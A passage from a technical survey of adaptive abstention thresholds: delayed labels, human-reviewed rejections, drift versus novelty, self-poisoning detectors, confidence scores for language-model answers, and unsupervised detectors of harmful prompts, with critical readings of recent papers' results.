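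The original method needs each step's label before the next update. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies labels that arrive τ steps late. With a delay of five, the outcome at step 1 sets the level for step 6, the outcome at step 6 sets the level for step 11, and so on. The procedure is equivalent to five separate copies of the original, each using a fifth of the data. The long-run bound therefore grows in proportion to the delay, so a delay of 10 inputs raises the 1.9 points above to 19.

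Whether a delay matters depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay τ with the time over which past errors remain informative. The ratio of the two explained performance well in simulations where each error resembled the one before it, but it was a weaker guide to overall performance when the size of the errors came in waves or the process switched between regimes. Delay can also cause overshoot, because a system may issue several predictions before anyone sees the effect of an update, and so may keep correcting an error that it has already fixed (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, 2026).

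In a clinic, labels cost money as well as time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the system receives a label only when it requests one. It handles delays by running interleaved copies, as El Halabi and Brandt do.

### When people review the rejected inputs

Whoever reviews the rejected inputs can record whether each one was novel. These reviews can't reveal novel inputs that the system answered, because nobody looks at the answered inputs. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), experts label every rejected input and, as an audit, a random share p of the answered ones.

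Suppose p is 20%, and the experts find 300 novel inputs among the rejected ones and 40 among the audited answers. Each audited one stands for five, so the system has answered about 200 novel inputs out of 500, a missed-novelty rate of 40%. (Read literally, the 2024 formula divides by the 340 novel inputs that the experts saw, which gives 59%. This errs on the safe side. A later paper by part of the team divides by 500.)

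The system then uses the lowest threshold at which the estimated missed-novelty rate, plus a margin for chance, is within the limit. The margin has to hold for every threshold and at every time, because the system keeps recalculating the threshold and its past thresholds determine which labels it gets. At first the system has no novel examples, so it abstains on every input and experts label them all.

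The table shows how long this lasted in simulations with a 5% limit on missed novelty and 20% audits, averaged over 10 runs.

| Novel fraction | Inputs before the system answers anything | Novel inputs among them | Inputs until missed novelty stays within 1 point of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |

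In simulations aiming for 80% confidence, the system needs about 354 novel inputs, regardless of their share of the stream. Testing one threshold fixed in advance at the same confidence would take only 32, if the system rejected all of them. The system needs the extra inputs so that it can change the threshold continually. The simulations also used a smaller margin than the theorem requires, with constants tuned by simulation, so the proven guarantee would take even longer.

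In return, this method limits the missed-novelty rate, which no threshold set from familiar data alone can do. The theorem assumes that nothing changes over time, but Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that changes in the familiar inputs or in the novel fraction don't affect this rate at a given threshold. These changes can, however, increase the number of false rejections.

A new kind of novel input breaks the guarantee. The old examples then dominate the estimate, and the system can miss too many novel inputs until the new examples outnumber the old ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues also tried estimating from only the most recent novel inputs. If the estimate minus its margin exceeds the limit, the system can discard its data and go back to sending everything to experts. In one simulation, the system detected the change sooner with a window of 5,000 novel inputs than with no window, but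 the window was too small for it to reach the best threshold afterwards. A window of 10,000 was a better compromise.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the reviewed inputs to retrain the score as well as move the threshold. This can reduce false rejections because the score is then trained on real novel inputs. The proof covers a version that estimates how often novel inputs are missed using only inputs that arrived after the current score was trained, for the same reason that a calibration set must be kept out of training.

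### When drift and novelty arrive together

Without reviewers, the operator has a stream of scores that may come from both drifted familiar inputs and novel ones. Applying the percentile rule to this stream keeps false rejections low but can miss most novel inputs. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) shows this with a fake-speech detector limited to 1% false alarms. Recomputing the threshold on a stream of genuine speech gave the ideal result, and the detector caught 70.7% of fakes. When 5% of the stream was fake, it caught only 17.2%. If fakes make up 5% of a stream, a rule that rejects the lowest-scoring 1% can catch at most a fifth of them.

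One remedy is to base the threshold on statistics that a few extreme scores barely affect, such as the median. In the same experiments, this kept false alarms near 1% until fakes exceeded about 10% of the stream. Another is to assume that the scores form two groups and set the threshold from the more familiar one. *CyberCane* (2026) tried this on incoming email, with a 1% limit on flagging legitimate messages. On one collection, the standard detectors still flagged 5.0% to 10.0% of legitimate messages. On older collections, the best standard detector flagged 0.2% to 3.4% of them.

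*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tests a correction supported by a proof. The study covers 96 combinations of model, familiar data and novel data, including images, text and scanned documents, and uses nearest-neighbour distance as the score. With an intended limit of 10% on false rejections, thresholds set from training data rejected 19.4% of familiar inputs, or 1.94 times the intended share. This ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 across four groups of models.

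A proper calibration set would probably have removed most of the excess in these benchmarks, since thresholds set on held-out familiar test data rejected 10.0%, the intended rate. Balachandran instead attributes the excess to drift between training and test data. The excess is strong evidence against calibrating on training examples, but weaker evidence about what happens when a clinic buys a new camera.

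The correction, called CDC, needs a set of old familiar scores and a window of recent unlabelled scores. With a limit of α on false rejections, it works as follows:

1. Compute the conformal p-value of each recent input against the old scores.
2. Estimate the novel fraction. Without drift, about half of familiar inputs have p-values above ½, while most novel ones should fall below it. Twice the share of p-values above ½ therefore estimates the familiar fraction, and the rest is the novel fraction. Add a margin for chance to get an upper estimate, u.
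3. Set the threshold so that the system would reject the lowest α(1 − u) of the window, minus a second margin for chance.
4. Apply this threshold to the next batch, then update the window and repeat.

With a window of 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the two margins are about 2.7 and 1.4 percentage points. If 5% of inputs are novel and step 2 estimates this correctly, u is 7.7%. With a 10% limit, the system then rejects the lowest-scoring 7.9% of the window, or 786 inputs. If these include all 500 novel inputs, the other 286 are familiar, which is 3% of the 9,500 familiar inputs. With a window of 200 inputs, the second margin alone exceeds 10%, so the system never abstains.

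The guarantee comes from considering the worst case, in which every rejected input is familiar. The false rejection rate is then at most α(1 − u)/(1 − π), where π is the true novel fraction. This bound is no more than α as long as u is at least π, whatever scores the novel inputs have.

### The assumption about contamination

The estimate in step 2 can be too low if many novel inputs look ordinary. Let d be the amount by which drift lowers the share of familiar inputs with p-values above ½, and let k be the share of novel inputs with p-values above ½. On average, the estimate is

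π + 2[(1 − π)d − πk].

CDC assumes that (1 − π)d is at least πk, which keeps the estimate from being too low on average. Drift that makes familiar inputs look less familiar raises the estimate, because the method counts some of it as novelty. Suppose 5% of inputs are novel, 20% of those have p-values above ½, and drift lowers the share of familiar inputs above ½ from 50% to 45%. The estimate is then 12.5%, which is too high and therefore safe. Without drift, it is 3%, which is too low, although the margin for chance may make up the difference.

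No one can check this assumption from unlabelled data. Balachandran therefore offers a second version, in which the operator replaces u with a fixed maximum, such as 10%. This version needs no assumption about what novel inputs look like, but the novel fraction must stay below the maximum.

When few inputs are novel, a wrong estimate has little effect on the limit on false rejections. Even if u is 0, the formula above gives at most α/(1 − π), which is 10.5% when 5% of inputs are novel and 20% when half are.

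Both versions also assume that the inputs in the window are drawn independently from the current stream. But novel inputs often come in bursts, as when a faulty sensor produces a run of strange readings. Balachandran proves a version for bursts, but with 4,000 inputs and bursts of up to 100, its margin is about 40 percentage points, so a system using it with a 10% limit would never abstain.

CDC still did well in the experiments without that extra margin. The main test used 1,695 runs in which the old threshold rejected at least 12% of familiar inputs and at most 10% of the stream was novel. CDC's false rejection rate averaged 4.2%, with a maximum of 7.5%. In the 840 runs with bursts, the mean was 4.1%.

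In exchange, CDC caught fewer novel inputs than an ideal threshold, which Balachandran set using held-out familiar data. In the median run, it caught 67% as many. The median was 78% for general-purpose image models and 59% for text models. Part of the loss comes from CDC using less than half of the 10% allowance, while the ideal threshold used all of it. Removing the margin for chance from the estimate of the novel fraction raised the median to 71%. Repeating the whole experiment with new random seeds gave 63%.

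### Two worlds with the same stream

Some loss of detection is unavoidable for any method that uses only unlabelled scores. Balachandran proves this by describing two situations that produce identical streams of scores. Suppose the limit on false rejections is 10%, and call the lowest-scoring 10% of the old familiar inputs the tail.

- **Drift:** Every input is familiar, but tail-like inputs have become more common. Of 10,000 inputs, 9,500 follow the old distribution and 500 are extra inputs with scores from the tail.
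- **Novelty:** The 9,500 familiar inputs follow the old distribution, and the other 500 are novel. Their scores happen to be distributed exactly like the tail.

In both cases, about 1,450 inputs have scores in the tail: 950 from the old distribution and the 500 additional ones. The scores are the same, so any method must choose the same threshold in both cases or, if it is randomized, choose each threshold with the same probability.

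In the drift case, all 10,000 inputs are familiar, so the 10% limit allows at most 1,000 rejections. In the novelty case, the same threshold also rejects 1,000 of the 1,450 tail inputs. The novel inputs are spread through the tail in the same way as the familiar ones, so the system catches about 69% of them. Someone who knew that the familiar inputs hadn't drifted could reject the whole tail, catching all 500 novel inputs while rejecting 950 of the 9,500 familiar ones, which is exactly 10%.

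In general, a method that respects the limit α under drift can catch at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the novel inputs in the matching novelty case.

| Novel fraction | Most it can catch with a 10% limit | With a 5% limit | With a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | 84.0% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 69.0% | 51.3% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 34.5% | 9.2% |

This cap applies only to what a method can guarantee, so a method can exceed it on a particular dataset, where novel inputs may look nothing like the familiar tail. CDC's overall median of 67% is close to 69%, but this doesn't show that CDC is nearly optimal. At novel fractions of 5% and 10%, its medians were 75% and 54% of the ideal, both slightly above the cap. Balachandran accepts that a better method could do well on such data.

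A few labels are enough to distinguish the two cases. In the drift case, none of the tail inputs are novel. In the novelty case, 500 of the 1,450 tail inputs (34%) are novel, so a reviewer who checked ten at random would have only about a 1.5% chance of finding no novel ones.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors adapt their score as well as their threshold. One kind stores inputs it has classified as novel and gives a lower score to any new input that resembles one of them. Another stores inputs it has classified as familiar. Neither kind uses labels, so a misclassified input stays in memory and affects later classifications. Balachandran calls this *self-poisoning*.

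A detector that adds the most novel-looking 10% of every batch to its memory of novel inputs will add familiar inputs when a batch contains no novel ones. Other familiar inputs like these then look more novel, so the detector is more likely to add them later.

Let ρ be the share of the memory that is wrong. Balachandran measured the share of new additions that are wrong and found that it closely follows a straight line, a + bρ. The memory settles where these two shares are equal, at ρ = a/(1 − b), or fills entirely with mistakes if that value is 1 or more. Across all the experiments, a was 0.048 and b was 0.947, which gives ρ = 91%. This fits the measurements: when novel inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the inputs stored as novel were familiar.

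Fitting the line separately for each novel fraction gives a different picture of the cause.

| Novel fraction | a | b | Share of memory that is eventually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The last column follows from the formula. The memory is worst when novel inputs are rarest, mostly because the detector adds more inputs than there are novel ones. If it adds 10% of its inputs and only 1% are novel, at least 90% of what it adds must be wrong. Earlier mistakes barely affect later ones in this case because b is almost zero, but this feedback matters more when novel inputs are more common.

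In streams with bursts and at most 10% novel inputs, detectors with a memory of novel inputs had an average AUROC 0.163 lower than the same score without a memory. The drop was 0.114 in a repeat with new seeds. In a smaller test, adding half of every batch to the memory instead of 5% increased the drop from 0.08 to 0.37. A memory of familiar inputs lowered AUROC by only 0.026 on average.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, uses the original score to compare each candidate for the memory with a frozen reference set of familiar examples. The memory's contents don't affect what is added, so wrong entries can't lead to more wrong entries. WARDEN also drops the fixed quota and, with the study's settings, admits an input only if its p-value is at most about 0.006. With batches of 64 and a reference set of 1,500, the system should add at most 0.62 familiar inputs per batch on average, with 95% confidence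 over the choice of reference set. In the main experiments, wrong entries never made up more than 11.1% of the memory.

This bound holds even if an attacker chooses the novel inputs, because mistaken additions are familiar inputs, which the attacker doesn't control. But the attacker can still make novel inputs hard to detect. When Balachandran moved each novel input nine-tenths of the way towards its nearest neighbour in the reference set, the share caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while false rejections stayed below their limit.

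The protected memory also brought no benefit. WARDEN splits its false-rejection allowance between the original score and the memory. In the median run, it detected 11 percentage points fewer novel inputs than the original score did with the whole allowance. On this evidence, an operator without labels gets better results by keeping the original score and updating only the threshold.

A frozen reference set goes out of date. In the experiments, the set came from held-out test data, so it matched the familiar inputs in the stream. If those inputs had drifted, more of them would have entered the memory by mistake.

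Human reviews can supply a fresh set of familiar inputs. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive with the error rates from the earlier example, and experts check every rejected input and a random 20% of the answered ones. After about 2,600 reviews, they will have identified 475 familiar inputs among the rejected and about 1,805 among the answered. Counting each of those answered inputs five times gives an unbiased estimate of the current score distribution for familiar inputs, which the operator can use to compute the next threshold.

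## Thresholds for language-model answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. To apply a threshold, the designer must turn these probabilities into one confidence score per answer. The percentile rule and the error bounds then work as they do for a classifier, but limiting selective error also requires someone to judge which calibration answers are right.

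### Turning token probabilities into one score

The *sequence likelihood* of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. It penalises long answers because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. *Length normalisation* uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

| Token probabilities | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised score |
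|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Twelve tokens at 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The two scores rank the first two answers in opposite orders. The third answer shows the weakness of averaging. If the low-confidence token is the year in a sentence about a treaty, the whole answer depends on it, but averaging it with nine high-confidence tokens hides the low confidence.

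Both scores also depend on wording. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It is Paris" with probability 0.4, it gives the same answer with a total probability of 0.9, but neither likelihood shows this. *Agreement between samples* deals with this by generating, say, ten answers at random, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the largest group's share as the score. This takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer and requires some way to tell which answers match. It also gives a perfect score to a mistake that the model makes every time.

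Multiple-choice questions are simpler, because a softmax over the options gives the maximum softmax probability again. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with the gap between the top two options and with the entropy of the model's output. With a 10% error target, the model answered 84% to 85% of a set of science questions under each of the three scores.

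A designer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) used this method with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave mostly round numbers such as 0.7 and 0.9. The model answered 63.0% of the 300 questions at a threshold of 0.83 and 17.3% at a threshold of 0.92. Nearly all of the 137 questions in between had the same stated confidence, so no threshold could make the model answer, for example, 40%.

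Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and their confidence scores change as they work. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) stops the reasoning when confidence in the current answer reaches a threshold. The threshold needed to meet the same error target varied widely depending on which confidence score was used. The designer also has to calibrate the whole stopping procedure, because a wrong answer can pass at any of the repeated checks. A wrong answer with a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks would pass at least one of them 64% of the time.

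The error limit for confident stops applies to confident wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the selective error can be higher than the limit.

### Labels from an automatic grader

Free-text answers rarely match a reference answer word for word, so designers often have a matching rule or another language model grade them. Let e be the true selective error, a the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and b the share of right answers that it fails. Then

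measured error = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b.

The error bounds apply to the error rate measured by the grader. A strict grader makes the system too cautious. If it passes no wrong answers but fails 5% of right ones, a true error of 5% is measured as 9.75%. A lenient grader is dangerous because it understates the error. If it fails no right answers but passes 30% of wrong ones, a true error of 14.3% is measured as 10%. Collecting more calibration examples tightens the bound on the measured rate but does not correct the grader's mistakes.

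If the designer knows an upper limit on a, the true error is at most the measured error divided by one minus that limit. With a limit of 20%, the measured error must be at most 8% to certify a true error of at most 10%. But the limit has to hold for the wrong answers the system gives confidently, and a grader may be most lenient on those. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models which choose among fixed options and language models used as judges make errors on the same items.

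Salem and colleagues tested the effect of random grading errors by flipping some of the correctness labels in their calibration set. They used Qwen3-4B and a target error of 10%.

| Labels flipped | Answer rate | True selective error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

Salem and colleagues welcome this as a safe way to fail, and the formula shows why. When a and b both equal the flip rate η, the measured error is e + η(1 − 2e), which is never below e as long as the model is right at least half the time. With 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect set of answers has a measured error of about 10%, so a threshold can pass only by chance. This reasoning does not apply to a grader that favours plausible wrong answers, because its mistakes lower the measured error.

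### What counts as familiar

For the skin classifier, a case is novel if the condition is not one of the 26, but a language model has no such list. It may correctly answer a question unlike any in the calibration set, or invent an answer to an ordinary-looking question about an event that never happened. In practice, "familiar" can only mean "produced in the same way as the calibration examples", and this applies to more than the questions.

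Salem and colleagues kept the science questions the same and changed the prompt. They set a threshold using a default prompt, again with Qwen3-4B and a 10% target, and applied it to two other prompts.

| Prompt | Threshold set on | Answer rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default prompt | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal wording | Default prompt | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Default prompt | 67.4% | 20.3% |
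| Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning prompt | 36.0% | 6.7% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the answer rate, but the error among the remaining answers was twice the target. A new threshold brought the error down to the target and eliminated almost half the answers.

### An early study of unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on SQuAD mixed with questions from another dataset. Softmax probabilities were a poor guide to when to abstain because the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions.

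They therefore trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict when the first would be wrong. They trained it on SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested it on a mixture that included a third dataset. Across five datasets other than SQuAD, the system could answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy with the calibrator, compared with 48% using softmax probabilities.

The benefit carried over to a kind of question the calibrator had never seen, which did not happen when Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on house numbers. However, 56% and 48% are the highest answer rates at which 80% accuracy was possible on the test mixture. These rates allow a comparison of two scores, but someone without labelled test questions would not have known which threshold to use.

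### Easy calibration questions and hard test questions

Salem and colleagues tested thresholds set in advance. They took 1,172 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, randomly assigned half to calibration, and repeated the split 500 times. The target error was 10%, with 95% confidence.

With the same mix of questions in both halves, Qwen3-4B had an average error of 7.0%, but its measured error exceeded 10% in 11% of splits. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the binomial bound already accounts for the set's size. Their method takes the loosest of 100 thresholds that pass, without correcting for the number of tests. The test half is also finite, so its measured error can exceed 10% by chance.

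They then set the threshold using only easy questions and applied it to hard ones, using another model's confidence to decide which questions were hard. Qwen3-4B got 23.3% of its answers to the hard questions wrong, more than twice the target. The guarantee covered only easy questions, so this result doesn't contradict it.

When difficulty was defined by Qwen3-4B's own score, a threshold set on easy questions rejected every hard one. This was almost guaranteed, because the hard questions were by definition the low-scoring ones. A threshold set on hard questions also rejected every easy one, although the model got only 0.8% of the easy questions wrong.

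A milder change between the calibration and test questions also caused problems. The calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while half of the test questions were hard. Another model again judged difficulty. The table shows how often the error exceeded 10%.

| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 2% |
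| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 7% |

The full method, HG-CRC, arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It tries the threshold for a question's difficulty level first and falls back on thresholds for larger groups. It applies the Bonferroni correction so the limit holds for every group at once. On ordinary splits, the overall error never exceeded 10% for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B in 500 attempts. But the answer rate fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

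Most of HG-CRC's protection came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared HG-CRC with a single threshold set to answer the same share of questions. For Qwen3-4B, the error in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% in 1.0% of splits with either method. HG-CRC's advantage is that it finds a strict enough operating point automatically, whereas the researchers had to set the single threshold using HG-CRC's answer rate on the test questions.

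Moving a threshold to another dataset usually made it too strict. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, which has harder exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of ARC questions. With a threshold set on 500 ARC questions, it answered 70.4%. Adding the MMLU-Pro questions to the calibration data lowered this to 41.7%. With only 25 ARC questions for calibration, it answered none, because 25 answers are too few to certify an error rate of at most 10% even if all of them are right. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions with thresholds set on MMLU-Pro.

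The team also tried to move thresholds between two sets of open-ended questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The models answered nothing, and Salem and colleagues conclude that thresholds do not transfer between such tasks. But the models also answered nothing with 500 TriviaQA questions for calibration. The simpler explanation is that no threshold could meet the 10% target on TriviaQA. If so, the experiment did not test transfer.

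### A stricter threshold after an alarm

Saeed and colleagues studied language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four familiar tasks, three times each. Their score comes from a small model that predicts errors from several signals, including the probability of the top option, its lead over the second, and the number of options.

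The system has two thresholds, one certified on 400 labelled examples of the familiar tasks and the other on examples from two "proxy" tasks, which stand in for future changes. The target error was 10%, with 90% confidence. The system normally uses the first threshold. It switches to the stricter of the two for inputs unlike the familiar ones, and for all inputs after an alarm indicates that the stream has changed.

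They tested each model in nine changed settings, including new subjects, different class mixes and reworded options, which gave 27 tests over the three training runs. The table compares the system with a baseline that applies a single threshold to the maximum softmax probability, certified on the familiar and proxy examples together. In this comparison, the system applies its stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs but has no alarm.

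| Model | Method | Answer rate | Selective error | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Maximum softmax probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SHIFT-JEV, stricter threshold for every input | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maximum softmax probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | SHIFT-JEV | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
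| Qwen3-4B | SHIFT-JEV, stricter threshold for every input | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 of 27 |

The learned score helped the smaller model a lot but barely helped the larger one. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the top option's probability doesn't transfer well between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77. Using the stricter threshold for every input gave the fewest violations, but the researchers noticed this only after seeing the results and want to confirm it on new data.

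The average errors understate how often the model's answers are wrong, because a setting in which it answers nothing counts as 0% error. In some settings, no threshold could have helped much. Even the most confident 5% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time on bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents and on financial news with 20 topics.

At the stricter target of 5%, the system could not certify a threshold on the familiar tasks in five of the six training runs, so it abstained on everything in those runs. Its lack of violations at that target is therefore not evidence that it is reliable.

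To test the alarm, they simulated streams of inputs that changed partway through, and compared the full system with a single threshold on a similar score. When the new inputs were exam questions from MMLU, the full system reduced Qwen3-0.6B's error after the change from 27.3% to 9.9%, and the share of streams above the target from 98% to 44%. With Qwen3-4B, 84% of streams were still above the target. On customer requests, half of which matched none of the offered intents, the full system lowered Qwen3-0.6B's answer rate from 14.0% to 4.6% and raised its error from 7.2% to 8.6%. The two systems use slightly different scores, so the alarm may not account for all of these differences.

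The alarm has to track more than confidence. When only the class mix changed, alarms based on confidence or on distance from familiar inputs went off in at most 1% of streams. An alarm that compared how often the model predicted each class with how often it usually does detected the change in 95% of streams for Qwen3-0.6B and 99% for Qwen3-4B, after about 36 inputs.

The closest equivalent to a novel input was a question with the correct option removed, so that any answer was wrong. SHIFT-JEV abstained on about 40% of these questions with either model. For Qwen3-4B, the abstention rate ranged from 14% to 72% across the three training runs, which used the same data and method.

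Changing the model also calls for a new threshold. After the models were trained further on new tasks, Saeed and colleagues certified a separate threshold for each task on 160 labelled examples. Qwen3-4B then answered 67.0% of the customer requests with an error of 3.5%. On the financial news, it answered only 22 of 300 test items and got 6 wrong. The updated Qwen3-0.6B had an error of 11.6% on the original tasks, slightly above the target. These results come from one training run of each model.

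### Removing part of the evidence

Ortiz tested the effect of giving a model less evidence for the same questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from 6. The score was the model's stated confidence. Ortiz chose the threshold of 0.71 using the same 300 questions, with no separate calibration set and no certified error limit.

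| Frames | Error with no threshold | Answer rate at 0.71 | Selective error at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

The model abstained more often, and the error rate among answered questions held steady, so the threshold worked if its purpose was to limit selective error. But with all the frames, the model made 18 errors in 191 answers. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, that would only guarantee an error rate below about 14% at 95% confidence.

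Ortiz nevertheless concludes that the model's confidence does not show when it lacks evidence, because average confidence fell by only 3.3% when the number of frames fell by two-thirds. That comparison is too demanding, because many of the questions can be answered from a few frames, and accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. Confidence fell by 3 points, from 0.83 to 0.80, which is close to the drop expected from a well-calibrated model.

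A second test supports Ortiz better. It used the token probabilities of the options as the score and gave the model six frames from the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The model's overconfidence therefore nearly doubled, from about 5 percentage points to 9.

Although the overall error rate stayed steady, it changed in opposite directions for different kinds of question. At the 0.71 threshold, errors on descriptive questions, such as what or who appears in the video, rose from 6 in 81 answers to 11 in 81, while errors on questions about the order of events fell from 9 in 53 to 3 in 40. These counts are small, so chance may explain some of the changes, but a system that received mostly descriptive questions might have exceeded the 10% level.

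### A detector fitted to safe prompts

An operator may want a language model to abstain on harmful requests, including kinds nobody has seen yet. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors for such requests from safe examples alone. They tested six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters.

Their simpler detector works as follows:

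1. Let the model respond, and record its internal activity at the last token of the response.
2. Convert this activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, does the conversion.
3. Group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters.
4. Measure how far a new example lies from the centre of the nearest cluster, using only the features that are most often active on safe data. A smaller distance means a more familiar input.

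The detector was built from 80% of about 206,000 safe examples per model, and the threshold was set to reject 5% of the remaining 41,000 or so. The same remaining examples were used for evaluation, so the 5% figure is true by construction. A separate calibration set that large would have given almost the same threshold, so the limit on false rejections is still believable for prompts like the safe examples.

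It failed on other kinds of harmless prompts. The table shows how often the same threshold rejected examples from two new harmless datasets, one of sentence completions and one of requests for help. It also shows how often the detector caught unsafe examples, both as an average over three categories and as the rate for all unsafe examples pooled.

| Model | New harmless inputs rejected | Unsafe caught, category average | Unsafe caught, pooled |
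|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0% | 67.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 45.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 12.3% | 53.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.2% | 26.4% | 0.4% |

Even on the more favourable measure, four of the six models rejected new harmless inputs more often than unsafe ones. The detector measures unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar prompt may be harmless. The two measures of detection are hard to reconcile, though both could be right if nearly all the unsafe examples belonged to one category that the detector almost always misses.

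The 5% rate also varied between kinds of safe prompt, as false rejection rates do between image classes. On Llama-3-8B, 98 clusters contained at least ten safe examples. The threshold rejected no safe examples in 71 of these and more than half in 7. The system would be nearly unusable for someone whose ordinary requests fell into one of those 7 clusters.

Chen and colleagues corrected the scores within each cluster using labels for roughly 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 new harmless ones, 1% of each group. This cut false rejections on the two new datasets to between 0.2% and 4.1%, and the corrected detector caught 68% to 98% of the pooled unsafe examples. The labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well the corrected detector would work on a third kind of harmless prompt or a new kind of attack.
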